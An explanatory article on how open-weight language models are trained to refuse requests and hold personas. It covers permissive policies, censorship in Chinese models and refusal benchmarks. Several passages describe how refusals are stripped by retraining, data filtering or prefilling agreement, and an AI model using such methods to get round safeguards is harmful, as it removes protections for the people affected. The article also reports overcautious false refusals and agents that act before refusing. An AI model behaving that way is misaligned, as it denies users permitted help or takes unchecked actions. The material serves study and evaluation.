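# Refusals and Personas in Open-Weight Language Models

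## What changes when a model's weights are public

An open-weight language model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters for anyone to download, run and alter. The parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how likely the model is to write any given word next. The developers of Claude and GPT keep their weights private and sell access through an API, a connection to the company's servers. Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and DeepSeek's models are among the best-known open-weight families in late 2026.

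Developers who release a model's weights rarely release everything that went into it. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, reserves the term "open source" for models also released with their training data and code, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2. Of the sixteen notable releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. Evaluators can therefore seldom read the examples that taught an open-weight model to refuse, though they can test its refusals as often as they like.

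A refusal is an answer that declines an entire request. A persona is the consistent character, voice and values that a model shows in conversation. Developers train both into a model fairly late, after it has learned to predict text, and anyone who has the weights can continue the training.

### From text predictor to assistant

A developer first trains a neural network on a very large body of text, adjusting its weights to assign a higher probability to each token (a word or a piece of one) that actually comes next. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may write an answer or five more questions, as in an exam paper. In *Hermes 3 Technical Report*, Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang (2024) observe that such a model may have learned to write news articles, 1990s web code and impassioned forum posts, and that the average user finds this range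 hard to control.

All the training that follows is called post-training, and it turns the base model into an assistant. Developers have three main methods for it and do not always use all of them.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. It still predicts the next token, but the text now consists of conversations, and the model usually learns only from predicting the answers. To make Hermes 3, Nous Research, a company that builds on other developers' open weights, trained Meta's Llama 3.1 on about 390 million tokens of conversation, of which about 270 million were in answers. The training software ignored the model's predictions for the other 120 million, so the model learned to respond to instructions but not to write them. SFT can also teach a model to refuse. If the example answers politely decline certain requests, the model becomes more likely to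 decline similar ones. Teknium and colleagues at Nous Research wanted a model that follows instructions with few moral objections, so they filtered refusals out of their examples.

Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of responses to the same request, one marked as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) compares the probability the model gives each response with the probability given by a frozen earlier copy, then adjusts the weights to make the better response more probable relative to the worse one. A related method, ORPO, needs no frozen copy and combines the comparison with SFT in a single stage. Whoever builds the pairs can make the model stricter by marking refusals as better than answers, or more permissive by doing the reverse. The gain in general ability can be small. In Hermes 3, DPO raised the smallest model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common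 misconceptions, from 56.4 to 58.7. It helped the larger models so little that Nous Research kept their SFT-only versions.

Reinforcement learning requires a way to score a model's answers, but no example answers. The model writes several answers, a program or a second model grades each one, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics the grader can check the result, and for code it can run tests. Refusals are harder to grade because somebody has to write down what a good answer to a dangerous or merely awkward request looks like. Developers now spend heavily on this stage. Brand and Lambert (2026) report in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that Xiaomi built its MiMo V2.6 Pro on the same base as the previous version and used far more computing for reinforcement learning. In October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked the new version first among open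 models.

Reinforcement learning is also the usual way to train a reasoning model, which writes a reasoning trace before its final answer. In the trace, the model breaks a problem into steps, tries an approach, checks it and sometimes starts again. Applications often hide or collapse the trace, but the model processes it like any other text. Each new token depends on all the tokens before it, so the model is likely to refuse if its trace reaches "this request breaks the rules" and to answer if it reaches "the user is a nurse and needs the dose".

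### One conversation as the model receives it

A model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, although a chat window shows each speaker's text in a separate box. A chat template, which is a set of fixed markers, marks which text comes from the system, the user and the assistant. During post-training, the model is trained on the same markers thousands of times and learns what sort of text belongs after each.

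Teknium and colleagues print a short example of the token sequence. It starts with a marker that opens the system's part, followed by the system prompt, the text that whoever runs the model places before a conversation to set its task, rules or persona. This one tells the model that it is a helpful assistant who pays close attention to detail and speaks only in Shakespearean prose. A marker closes that part and another opens the user's turn, in which the user asks how many times the letter "r" occurs in "strawberry". Markers then close the user's turn and open the assistant's turn, where the prepared text ends. The model generates the rest, one token at a time. In this example, it wrote "In faith, mine careful count reveals a trio" and continued in the same style. When the model produces the marker that ends its turn, the software stops it and shows the answer. A reasoning model would have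 put its trace at the start of the assistant's turn.

The system prompt describes the persona, and the answer shows it, here in the words "in faith" and "mine". The rest of the persona comes from training. Many developers train in a default character that appears even when the system prompt is blank. Nous Research instead trained Hermes 3 to take its character from the system prompt, and when that prompt was empty, the largest version did not necessarily behave as a helpful assistant.

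A refusal appears where the answer would have been. If a user asked for working ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, a model trained to refuse such requests would begin its turn with something like "I cannot help with that", possibly in the style of an assigned persona. The model produces these words because they are the most probable continuation at that point, not because a switch inside it blocks the request. Anything that changes the probabilities can therefore change the outcome, including further training, a different system prompt, or a few words of agreement that someone types at the start of the assistant's turn before the model takes over. When the system prompt and the user conflict, the outcome depends on how well the developer has trained in a role hierarchy, a rule for whose instruction takes priority.

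### Hosted and downloaded models

A hosted model runs on a company's servers, and every request and answer passes through that company's software. The host can put its own system prompt ahead of the customer's messages. It can screen traffic with a guard model (a separate classifier that checks requests or answers for harmful content), keep logs, search them for abuse and close an offender's account. It can also replace the model with a retrained version or withdraw it. The filters, monitoring and account bans are provider-side safeguards, which are not part of the weights. A tester who sends harmful requests to a hosted service measures the model's trained refusals and the host's filters together, and often cannot tell which one stopped a request.

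People who run a downloaded model on their own machine write the whole system prompt or leave it out, and they see the full reasoning trace. No request leaves the machine. Amazon (2026), introducing its open-weight model Ergo, reported that customers wanted to run a model on their own hardware or customise it with their own data. Local servers also matter to users with strict privacy requirements, according to the People's Daily article *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). But the developer's abuse team can't see a prompt that stays on a local machine, whether it is on a hospital's server to protect patients or on a criminal's laptop. The title of CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reflects this worry.

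Small organisations can train open-weight models further. The main training run for the smallest Hermes 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, took 147 GPU-hours on 48 GPUs, or about three hours. The largest, with 405 billion parameters, took 2,086 GPU-hours on 128 GPUs, or about sixteen hours. Those runs changed how the models respond to instructions in general, and a run that targets only refusals can be smaller.

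The developer also cannot cut anyone off. It can take down the download page, but copies on other people's disks keep working, so a release is in practice irreversible. The developer's remaining control is the licence. Lambert lists DeepSeek's models under the MIT licence and Qwen's under Apache 2.0, both of which allow nearly any use. Meta's Llama and Muse models come with acceptable-use policies. Google reserved a right to restrict use remotely in its terms for the first three generations of Gemma, but gave it up with Gemma 4. Courts have tested few of these conditions. Licences can restrain companies that have lawyers and customers, but they do little to restrain anonymous users.

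Governments have a similar difficulty with altered copies. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security restricted DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement. Brand and Lambert thought it was unclear how the restriction would apply to models that others had fine-tuned from DeepSeek's weights.

Many people use open-weight models without downloading them, because companies other than the developer host them. People's Daily reported that Chinese models processed 119.1 trillion tokens in one week of November 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. A host can add any safeguard that the developer of a closed model can, but customers can avoid it by switching hosts or downloading the weights. A model with the same weights may therefore refuse a harmful request on one website and comply with it on another, so a test result means little unless the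 tester states the exact weights, the system prompt and the host.

### The main families in late 2026

Alibaba now publishes the weights of some models and withholds others. In November 2026 it launched its largest new model, Qwen4-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, noted that the company had published the weights of earlier Qwen flagships but withheld these. Early in December it released a smaller model for local use, described in TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). This model has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, which keeps it fast on modest hardware.

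American companies have returned to open weights over the same months. In *Podcast #21*, Lambert (2026) called Ergo the best American open-weight model in some time. The table lists a recent open-weight release from each of the main families.

| Family | Developer | Recent open-weight release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Alibaba | Qwen4-35B-A3B, December 2026 | TechNode |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro, autumn 2026 | People's Daily |
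| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash 1017, October 2026 | Brand and Lambert |
| GLM | Zhipu | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Lambert (lecture) |
| MiMo | Xiaomi | V2.6 Pro, autumn 2026 | Brand and Lambert |
| Ergo | Amazon | Ergo, December 2026 | Amazon |
| Nemotron | NVIDIA | Nemotron 4 Super, December 2026 | Lambert (podcast) |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines | Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | Lambert (podcast) |
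| Beam | Reflection AI | Beam 1.0, October 2026 | Brand and Lambert |
| Muse | Meta | Muse Spark Open, 2026 | Lambert (lecture) |

Amazon's comparisons also include Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral. Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss remain available under the Apache 2.0 license.

Each model name also covers many altered copies. Developers had built more than 170,000 derivatives of Qwen alone, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of the autumn report by Hugging Face, which hosts over three million public models. Any of those derivatives may refuse more requests than the original, or fewer.

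According to the same account, leading open models match closed models' scores two to five months later. The gap varies a good deal by task. In Amazon's published results, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 77.9% of the problems in DeepSWE, a software engineering test, while Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 solved 71.3%. On Terminal-Bench Science, Kimi scored 35.7% and Claude scored 61.2%. A refusal only prevents tasks the model could otherwise have done, so how much a missing refusal matters depends much more on the model's scores in that field than on its average score.

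Older releases also stay in circulation. Lambert's list of open weights that researchers have used includes Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Researchers can repeat an experiment on these models years later using identical files, which they can't do with a retired hosted model. However, findings about refusals often come from models two or three generations behind the ones in the table.

Anyone who builds or evaluates an open-weight model faces three questions. When does the model refuse, and how much can its developer control that? What keeps its persona and instructions in place once other people write the system prompt and continue the training? What are the advantages and disadvantages of a permissive model compared with a strict one?

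## Choosing what the model should refuse

Before training a model to refuse requests, a developer has to decide which ones it should refuse. One option is a fixed list of the kinds of content the model is trained to refuse for everybody. Another is a permissive policy, where the developer trains in few refusals and leaves the decision to whoever runs the model. The developer can also supply a model that reads its policy at run time, so that the deployer, the person or company that offers the system to users, writes the rules. Nous Research's Hermes models follow a permissive policy, and OpenAI has released open-weight models for each of the other two approaches.

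### Nous Research and neutral alignment

Nous Research bases its policy on the view that guardrails belong in applications. In the Hermes 3 report, Teknium and colleagues argue that a language model has very little power to act by itself, and that people give it that power when they build applications around it. They write that for Hermes "there is no such thing as latent thoughtcrime", and argue that a model that refuses on moral grounds rules out lines of thought in advance.

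This argument is persuasive for a bank that runs Hermes behind a customer-service page, because the bank can filter requests and keep logs. But someone who runs Hermes on a laptop may use it through only a chat window, in which case nobody has to add the guardrail that Nous Research left out.

Nous Research uses the term "neutral alignment" for training a model to follow instructions with few moral objections of its own. For Hermes 3, the company filtered out refusals and chose examples that taught the model to follow the system prompt and the user's request exactly. Roleplay made up about 6% of the tokens, and a category called "steering and alignment" another 2.5%. The company kept a large part of this dataset for Hermes 4 and expanded it to about 5 million examples, as Teknium, Jin and colleagues report in *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025). On the download page for the 14-billion-parameter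 version, Nous Research describes the model as "aligned to you".

The word "neutral" fits a model that writes the best case for either side of a tax debate. It fits less well when the model writes a threatening letter for anyone who wants one, because that favours the sender over the recipient. Deleting refusals also leaves other values in place, because the model still learns from text that other models wrote. DeepSeek-R1, for example, supplied some of the reasoning traces and answers for Hermes 4.

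Nous Research does not count every refusal as a fault. To build its own test, RefusalBench, it sorted the requests that leading models usually refuse into 32 categories and wrote 166 prompts to cover them. In 29 categories, a model earns credit for answering. In the other three it earns credit for refusing:

- harm specific to minors
- exploitation and human trafficking
- suicide and self-harm

Teknium and colleagues do not explain why they chose these three exceptions, but all three concern people who cannot consent or who may be in immediate danger. The exceptions change how the test scores an answer and do not by themselves train the model to refuse. Higher scores mean fewer refusals outside the exceptions. The largest Hermes 4 scored 57.1 in reasoning mode, and gpt-oss-120b scored 5.6.

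### The content policy behind gpt-oss

OpenAI used a fixed list for gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two reasoning models it released with open weights in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), both follow the company's safety policies by default. The categories in OpenAI's safety tests show what those policies cover: hate, harassment and extremism; self-harm; some kinds of personal data; sexual content that is exploitative, illicit or involves minors; and advice on violent or nonviolent illicit activity. OpenAI taught the models to reason about these policies before answering. In *Introducing gpt-oss*, OpenAI promises developers the same safety standards as in its recent proprietary models.

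The rules for people who use gpt-oss-20b are much looser than the rules for the model. OpenAI's *Usage Policy* for it is two sentences long and requires only that users obey the law. The Apache 2.0 licence also lets them modify the weights. The model may therefore refuse a lawful request, and the user can lawfully retrain it to comply.

OpenAI treats the list as a default that others can change. In the model card, it acknowledges that attackers could fine-tune the refusals away and says that some deployers will need extra safeguards to match those in OpenAI's own products. A fixed list protects users even when a deployer adds no safeguards, but the same list has to serve a school, a hospital and a security firm, and changing it means training the model again.

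### A policy written by the deployer

In October 2025 OpenAI released two further models, fine-tuned from gpt-oss, that avoid this retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes them as guard models that take a written policy and the content to judge under it. The guard model reasons about how the policy applies, then outputs a verdict with its reasoning. It does not answer the user's request, and the deployer decides what to do with the verdict. For example, a gaming forum could write a policy against posts about cheating, and a review site could write one against fake reviews.

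An ordinary guard model learns from thousands of labelled examples and is not given the policy that the labellers applied. Its developer has to retrain it to change the policy, whereas a deployer of gpt-oss-safeguard edits the written policy. OpenAI recommends this method for new kinds of harm, for subtle subjects and for deployers with few examples. It also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that reasoning about every message takes time and computing power. OpenAI's internal version has used as much as 16% of the total computing power in some recent launches. To reduce this use, the company first runs small, fast classifiers to select the content that needs closer review.

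A deployer could put such a guard model in front of Hermes, which would provide the outer safeguard that Nous Research assumes in its argument. The guard would restrain the deployer's customers but not the deployer, who can write an empty policy or one that blocks criticism of the deployer's government.

### Arguments for refusing less

Eric Hartford's 2023 essay *Uncensored Models* is an early statement of the permissive case. Hartford had removed refusals and answers judged biased from the training data for WizardLM, an open model, and repeated its fine-tuning on the remaining data. The essay explains and defends this method. Hartford also conceded that it was "unarguably a good thing" for popular public chatbots to resist dangerous questions, a point that later arguments often leave out.

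A **false refusal** is a refusal of a harmless request. Hartford found one in WizardLM's training data, where a user playing a spy wanted to hide "MEET ME TONIGHT" in the last letters of some quotations about success. The example answer declined to assist with espionage. ChatGPT typically wrote the answers in such datasets, so Hartford argued that open models were learning its refusals without anyone having chosen them. The objection is sound, but it supports changing which requests a model refuses more than removing refusals altogether. A developer could replace the bad example with a solved puzzle and keep the refusals that protect someone.

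**Fiction.** Novels contain murderers and torturers, and Hartford complained that many models would not help write such characters. Teknium and colleagues observed a milder problem in 2025, which they call "policy rigidity". When given plainly fictional prompts, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 frequently added disclaimers or reworded their answers to fit safety rules, while Hermes 4 more often stayed in character. The evidence is a set of sample conversations chosen by Hermes 4's own developer, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is. The usual reply is that fiction can contain instructions that work in real life, such as a character's recipe for a nerve agent. A policy can meet both concerns by allowing any theme and refusing technical detail that would work outside the story.

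An employee testing the security of a company's server may need the same attack code as a criminal, and their requests can be identical, so a strict model refuses both. The criminal can then switch to an altered copy that doesn't refuse, while the employee may have to use the version the company approved, so the refusal can hurt the defender more. But many would-be attackers lack the skill or patience to find and run an altered model, and a refusal still stops some of them. How much harm refusals prevent depends on the model's capability. When OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b for attack tasks, the model stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high cyber capability, which suggests that its refusals prevent less harm than a stronger model's would.

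**User autonomy.** Hartford compares a model to a toaster, a knife and a lighter, which do what their owner wants, while the owner is responsible for how they are used. The comparison works best for a person using a downloaded model alone, and less well when the harm falls on somebody else or the user is unable to make a sound decision. After the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz gave Hartford a grant, 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI* criticised uncensored models for their answers about suicide. Nous Research, which shares much of Hartford's outlook, scores refusals on that subject as correct.

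**Distrust of one company's morals.** Hartford believes that models trained on ChatGPT's answers absorbed American popular culture and a progressive political bias, and that every country, party and religion deserves its own model. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Public-facing censorship is safety theater* guessed that tens or even hundreds of millions of centrist, conservative and libertarian people distrust large technology companies' restrictions for similar reasons, but cited no survey. Somebody still has to decide which answers are biased, and a reader commenting on Hartford's essay asked whether deleting them would simply add Hartford's own bias in another direction.

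Moral disagreement is also a better argument for letting each group write its own rules than for having no rules. Hartford partly agrees and calls the goal "composable alignment," in which each group starts with a model that has no refusals and adds its own. A guard model now makes adding refusals fairly easy, but it can only add restrictions, so a group that wants fewer refusals than the underlying model gives still needs to start from a more permissive model.

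### Political refusals

Refusing to explain bomb-making protects possible victims. Most of the case for refusing such dangerous requests doesn't apply to questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre, where a refusal protects a government from criticism. Chinese developers also have less freedom to choose what their models refuse, because China's 2023 rules on generative AI require public services to uphold "core socialist values". The rules also ban content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image, and require services that could shape public opinion to pass a security assessment before launch.

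In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, a hundred times each. In Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the questions, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and BaiChuan 60%, while models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8%. The gap narrowed sharply on 30 less sensitive topics, so general caution or weaker technology cannot explain all of it. Refusal rates differed less between Chinese and English than between developers' countries. Pan and Xu caution that this comparison cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals.

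More recent models vary widely in how often they refuse requests critical of China. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compared requests about benign political claims with requests about claims critical of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the benign set and 18% of the China-critical set. Compliance fell by 55 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 64 for Kimi K3, but by under 10 for ten of the nineteen models tested. In an earlier study, *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about figures from other regions. Some of the responses that study counted as refusals were only statements that the model did not know the person.

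*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested what triggers these refusals by changing only the country in a request. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the activity took place in China than in a foreign or fictional country. They also refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests to criticise the government, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. Political scientists have found the same priority in Chinese censorship of social media, which targets collective action more than criticism. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) reported no effect of country on refusals, but it drew its prompts from existing controversial or censored content. Changing only the country in a request isolates its effect better.

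Western models also refuse political content. The same 2025 study found that Meta's Llama 3.1, like DeepSeek-R1, refused political content with negligible malicious intent. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, tested requests for critical flyers and poems about different jurisdictions. The board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* warns that applications built on many major models could unintentionally spread some governments' speech restrictions.

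#### Restrictions in the weights and at the host

Some political refusals come from the service hosting a model rather than from its weights, and anyone who downloads the model needs to know which. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) sent 646 sensitive topics to DeepSeek's own service, which sometimes returned the error "Content Exists Risk". Moonshot AI's service blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts in *InfoOps Bench* before Kimi K3 could respond.

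Other refusals are built into the downloaded weights. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek-R1 censors and tried them on DeepSeek-V3, an earlier general model that contributed to R1's training. V3 censored about 13% of them. R1's later training therefore probably added many of its political refusals, although any other model would look less censored on prompts chosen because R1 censors them. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that R1's restrictions also pass to distilled models, which are smaller models trained on its answers. A developer who uses a Chinese model to write training examples should check them for censorship, just as Hartford checked for ChatGPT's refusals.

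An empty reasoning trace is a useful sign that R1 is refusing. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that R1 skipped its reasoning in almost every refusal. When the researchers forced it to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless queries, it refused only three, so skipping the reasoning does little to cause a refusal.

Counting refusals misses answers that are wrong or evasive. Pan and Xu found that about 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for models from outside China. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Liu and colleagues found that some models switched from refusing to deflecting when prompted in Chinese. A model trained to stop saying "I cannot discuss this" may therefore still give the official account.

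#### R1 1776

In early 2025, the AI search company Perplexity tried to remove both problems from DeepSeek-R1 by training it further on subjects that the Chinese Communist Party censors. The resulting model is called *R1 1776*. Human experts first listed about 300 censored topics, and Perplexity used the list to build a multilingual classifier. According to Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*, the company then ran the classifier on prompts that its users had given it permission to use, and kept those flagged with high confidence. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that Perplexity collected 40,000 prompts this way and paired them with factual answers for the training.

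eWeek describes one comparison. Asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, the original R1 avoided the financial question and restated China's claim to the island. R1 1776 analysed the risks, including Chinese export bans and cyberattacks. For a wider test, Perplexity had human annotators and language models judge answers to more than 1,000 examples in several languages. It reported that the model engaged with the sensitive subjects and kept its ability in mathematics and reasoning. Perplexity chose the topics, wrote the test and judged the answers, so "unbiased", the company's word for the model, is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. R1 1776 does show that an outside company can change a narrow set of refusals in someone else's weights without aiming for a model that answers everything.

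### Five requests under three policies

The table applies each kind of policy to the same five requests. The fixed list follows the categories in OpenAI's model card, and the permissive column follows the scoring of RefusalBench. The third policy is that of a hypothetical company that trains security staff. It allows fiction, political writing and attack code for machines in the company's own lab, but blocks drug recipes and self-harm methods. The table shows the outcomes each policy calls for, which a real model will sometimes fail to produce.

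| Request | Fixed list | Permissive policy | Deployer's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A torture scene for a crime novel | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Attack code for a known server flaw | Refuse if the purpose appears illicit | Answer | Answer for lab machines only |
| A recipe for methamphetamine | Refuse | Answer | Refuse |
| Methods of suicide | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse and show a helpline |
| A flyer for a peaceful protest in Beijing | Answer | Answer | Answer |

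A developer subject to China's rules would probably add the flyer to its fixed list. The attack code is harder to decide on in advance, because the request doesn't show who owns the server. The training company can work that out, since it knows its customers and its own machines.

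## Measuring refusals and false refusals

After choosing a policy, a developer has to find out how often the model follows it. The basic test is to send the model a set of requests and count how many it refuses. The count is easy to misread because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests, and people can disagree about whether an answer is a refusal.

Results are also hard to compare because testers have used different tests. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey that counted 102 safety benchmarks (fixed tests for comparing models) published since 2018. Testers had run only 12 of them on leading models by March 2024.

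### Pairing harmful requests with harmless ones

A useful test includes both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. XSTest has 450 short prompts, 250 harmless and 200 unsafe. A harmless prompt might ask how to kill (stop) a Python process, while its unsafe counterpart asks about killing a person. A model that refuses whenever the word "kill" appears does well on the unsafe prompts and badly on the harmless ones, while a model that answers everything does the reverse.

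XSTest is now too easy to separate the leading models well. In AIMS's *XSTest*, a Stanford lab lists the answers of 81 models and marks the test as saturated. The test is still useful to someone who has just fine-tuned an open-weight model, because it quickly shows a large shift toward refusing too much or too little.

OR-Bench, from 2024, is a much larger test of false refusals. Language models wrote harmful requests, rewrote them into harmless ones that still sound alarming, and checked the results. The benchmark has about 80,000 harmless prompts, including a harder subset of about 1,000, and 600 harmful ones to catch models that answer everything. Automation makes it easy to write new prompts once the old ones become too easy for models. But the harmless labels depend on the checking models' judgement, and some of the prompts may be borderline.

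Scale AI's *Fortress* covers more serious subjects: weapons, political violence and terrorism, and crime. Experts wrote more than 1,000 harmful prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, each paired with a harmless prompt on a similar topic. For example, a request for a plan to repeat a crime may be paired with a request for the history of that crime. Scale AI reports a risk score, which measures how much harmful detail a model gives in response to the harmful prompts, and the percentage of harmless prompts the model refuses. Lower is better for both.

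| Model | Weights | Risk score, harmful prompts | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 12.96 | 21.07% |
| o1 | Closed | 19.38 | 5.05% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 20.61 | 6.03% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 47.18 | 1.68% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Open | 56.43 | 1.19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | Closed | 61.68 | 1.58% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 74.39 | 0.49% |

These older models show the trade-off well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the smallest amount of harmful detail and refused about a fifth of the harmless prompts. DeepSeek R1 gave the most harmful detail and refused almost no harmless prompts. But the size of the trade-off varies a great deal. OpenAI's o1 had a risk score 42 points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's and refused only 3.5 percentage points more of the harmless prompts. A developer can therefore remove many harmful answers without making the model much more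 annoying to use.

Testers also need pairs of harmful and harmless tasks for agents, which are models that act through tools such as a web browser or a command line. *AgentHarm Benchmark* describes a test with both versions of tasks in areas such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. If an agent can't complete the harmless version, it may lack the skill, so its failure on the harmful version is weak evidence of a refusal.

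Someone has to decide which half of a paired test is harmless. A request for attack code might count as harmful in a public benchmark but as ordinary work under the policy of a company that trains security staff. A developer with an unusual policy therefore needs to write some of its own pairs, preferably close to the boundary between what its policy allows and forbids.

### Deciding what counts as a refusal

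In hedged compliance, a model warns the user or declines the request, then supplies the content anyway. For example, it may open with "I can't help with that", describe the danger, and then give the instructions. The warning does little good when the request is harmful, because the reader can skip it. A user with a harmless request still gets an answer, though the warning is irritating. A test should therefore count refusals, hedged compliance and compliance separately, and keep the counts for harmful and harmless requests apart.

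Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) shows how much these categories matter. The London-based non-profit tested 27 models with almost 2,500 prompts in all, each asking for something that would help a terrorist. The prompts were questions in English with no follow-up. Outright refusals made up 57% of the responses, and hedged compliance another 15%. A grader that checked only the opening words for a refusal would have reported a refusal rate of 72%.

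The non-profit also graded how useful the responses were. About a third gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. Since 43% of the responses were not full refusals, roughly one in ten neither fully refused nor helped much. These numbers support Tech Against Terrorism's argument that the severity of the help matters more than how often a model declines. A refusal rate counts a vague answer and a working bomb recipe equally as compliance, even though the recipe is much more likely to lead to someone's death.

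Agents can also act before they refuse. In December 2026 Arena, a company that ranks models by users' blind votes, published a preview of a safety test for agents. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), Arena searched 180,000 real conversations and picked out 735 dangerous requests involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. It gave them to 15 open-weight models in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet connection or real accounts. In 29.5% of cases, the model eventually refused but had already taken an action. These actions did no harm in the sandbox, but an agent with access to a real email account might have sent an email before refusing. Testers therefore need to grade an agent's actions as well as its final text.

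Models complied with the harmful request in 26.9% of runs that began with tool use, compared with 2.1% of runs that began with text. Making a model write something first might therefore reduce compliance, but the comparison doesn't prove that it would, because a model may be more likely to start with text when it has already recognised the request as harmful.

#### Graders and their errors

Most testers can't read thousands of answers themselves, so they use software to grade them. The simplest grader searches for phrases such as "I cannot". It counts answers that hedge but still comply as refusals, and it would miss a refusal written in Shakespearean prose by a model with an unusual persona. Most testers now use a second language model to grade the answers.

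The instructions for that second model can be broad or detailed. For RefusalBench, Teknium and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 to identify refusals. For each harmful prompt, Scale AI gives its graders four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the answer contains specific harmful information. Three models from different companies answer each question, and the majority decides. The tested model's risk score on that prompt is the percentage of questions answered "yes". These checklists take far more work to prepare, but they distinguish vague answers from dangerous ones.

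Graders make mistakes even when they only have to identify which letter a model chose, which is easier than judging whether a long, evasive answer is a refusal. When Teknium and colleagues checked a popular testing program on a multiple-choice science exam, the program's reading of the answers disagreed with GPT-4o's in 7.3% of cases.

Small grading errors matter most for strict models. Suppose a model complies with 2% of harmful requests, and the grader mistakes 2% of its refusals for compliance. The measured compliance rate will be almost 4%, about twice the true figure. The same error would hardly change the result for a model that complies half the time. Before trusting a low compliance rate, a tester should read every answer that the grader marked as compliance, along with a random sample of the rest.

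Scores also depend on how a benchmark treats missing answers. Some hosts block a prompt before it reaches the model. Scale AI gives a blocked harmful prompt a risk score of zero, which is reasonable because the user received nothing harmful. But it does not count a blocked harmless prompt as a refusal, even though the user received nothing useful. A service whose filter blocks too many prompts can therefore lower its risk score without raising its false-refusal score. This favours hosted models over open-weight models run on a tester's own machine, where no filter screens the prompts.

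### How many prompts and how many tries

RefusalBench shows how much uncertainty a small test leaves. Teknium and colleagues wrote its 166 prompts by hand and averaged the scores over five runs. In the selection below, a higher score means fewer refusals, except in the three categories where refusing raises the score.

| Model | Weights | RefusalBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 405B (reasoning) | Open | 57.1 |
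| Grok 4 | Closed | 51.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Open | 28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Closed | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | Open | 16.7 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 11.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 5.6 |

Each model would have scored somewhat differently on different prompts. We can estimate this variation by treating the 166 prompts as a random sample of all requests of this kind. The standard error of a model's score is then √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share of the *n* prompts on which the model earns credit. For Hermes 4, that is √(0.571 × 0.429 / 166), or about 0.038. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 7.5 points, to each side of its score of 57.1, so it runs from about 50 to 65.

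Grok 4's 51.3 lies inside that range, so the test gives only weak evidence that Hermes 4 is more permissive. The difference between Hermes 4 and gpt-oss-120b is far too large for chance to explain. Comparing two models prompt by prompt is more precise than comparing their totals, because both models are tested on the same easy and hard prompts. Averaging over five runs removes some of the randomness in the answers, which makes the true margin a little smaller than 7.5 points. But repeating the same 166 prompts cannot show how a model would handle others. Halving the margin would take about four times as many prompts.

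The calculation also assumes that the prompts are a fair sample, but Nous Research wrote them rather than drawing them at random. It also makes the highest-scoring model in the table. Scores on its test still differed widely among other companies' models, and Nous Research published the answers from its evaluations so that others can check the grading.

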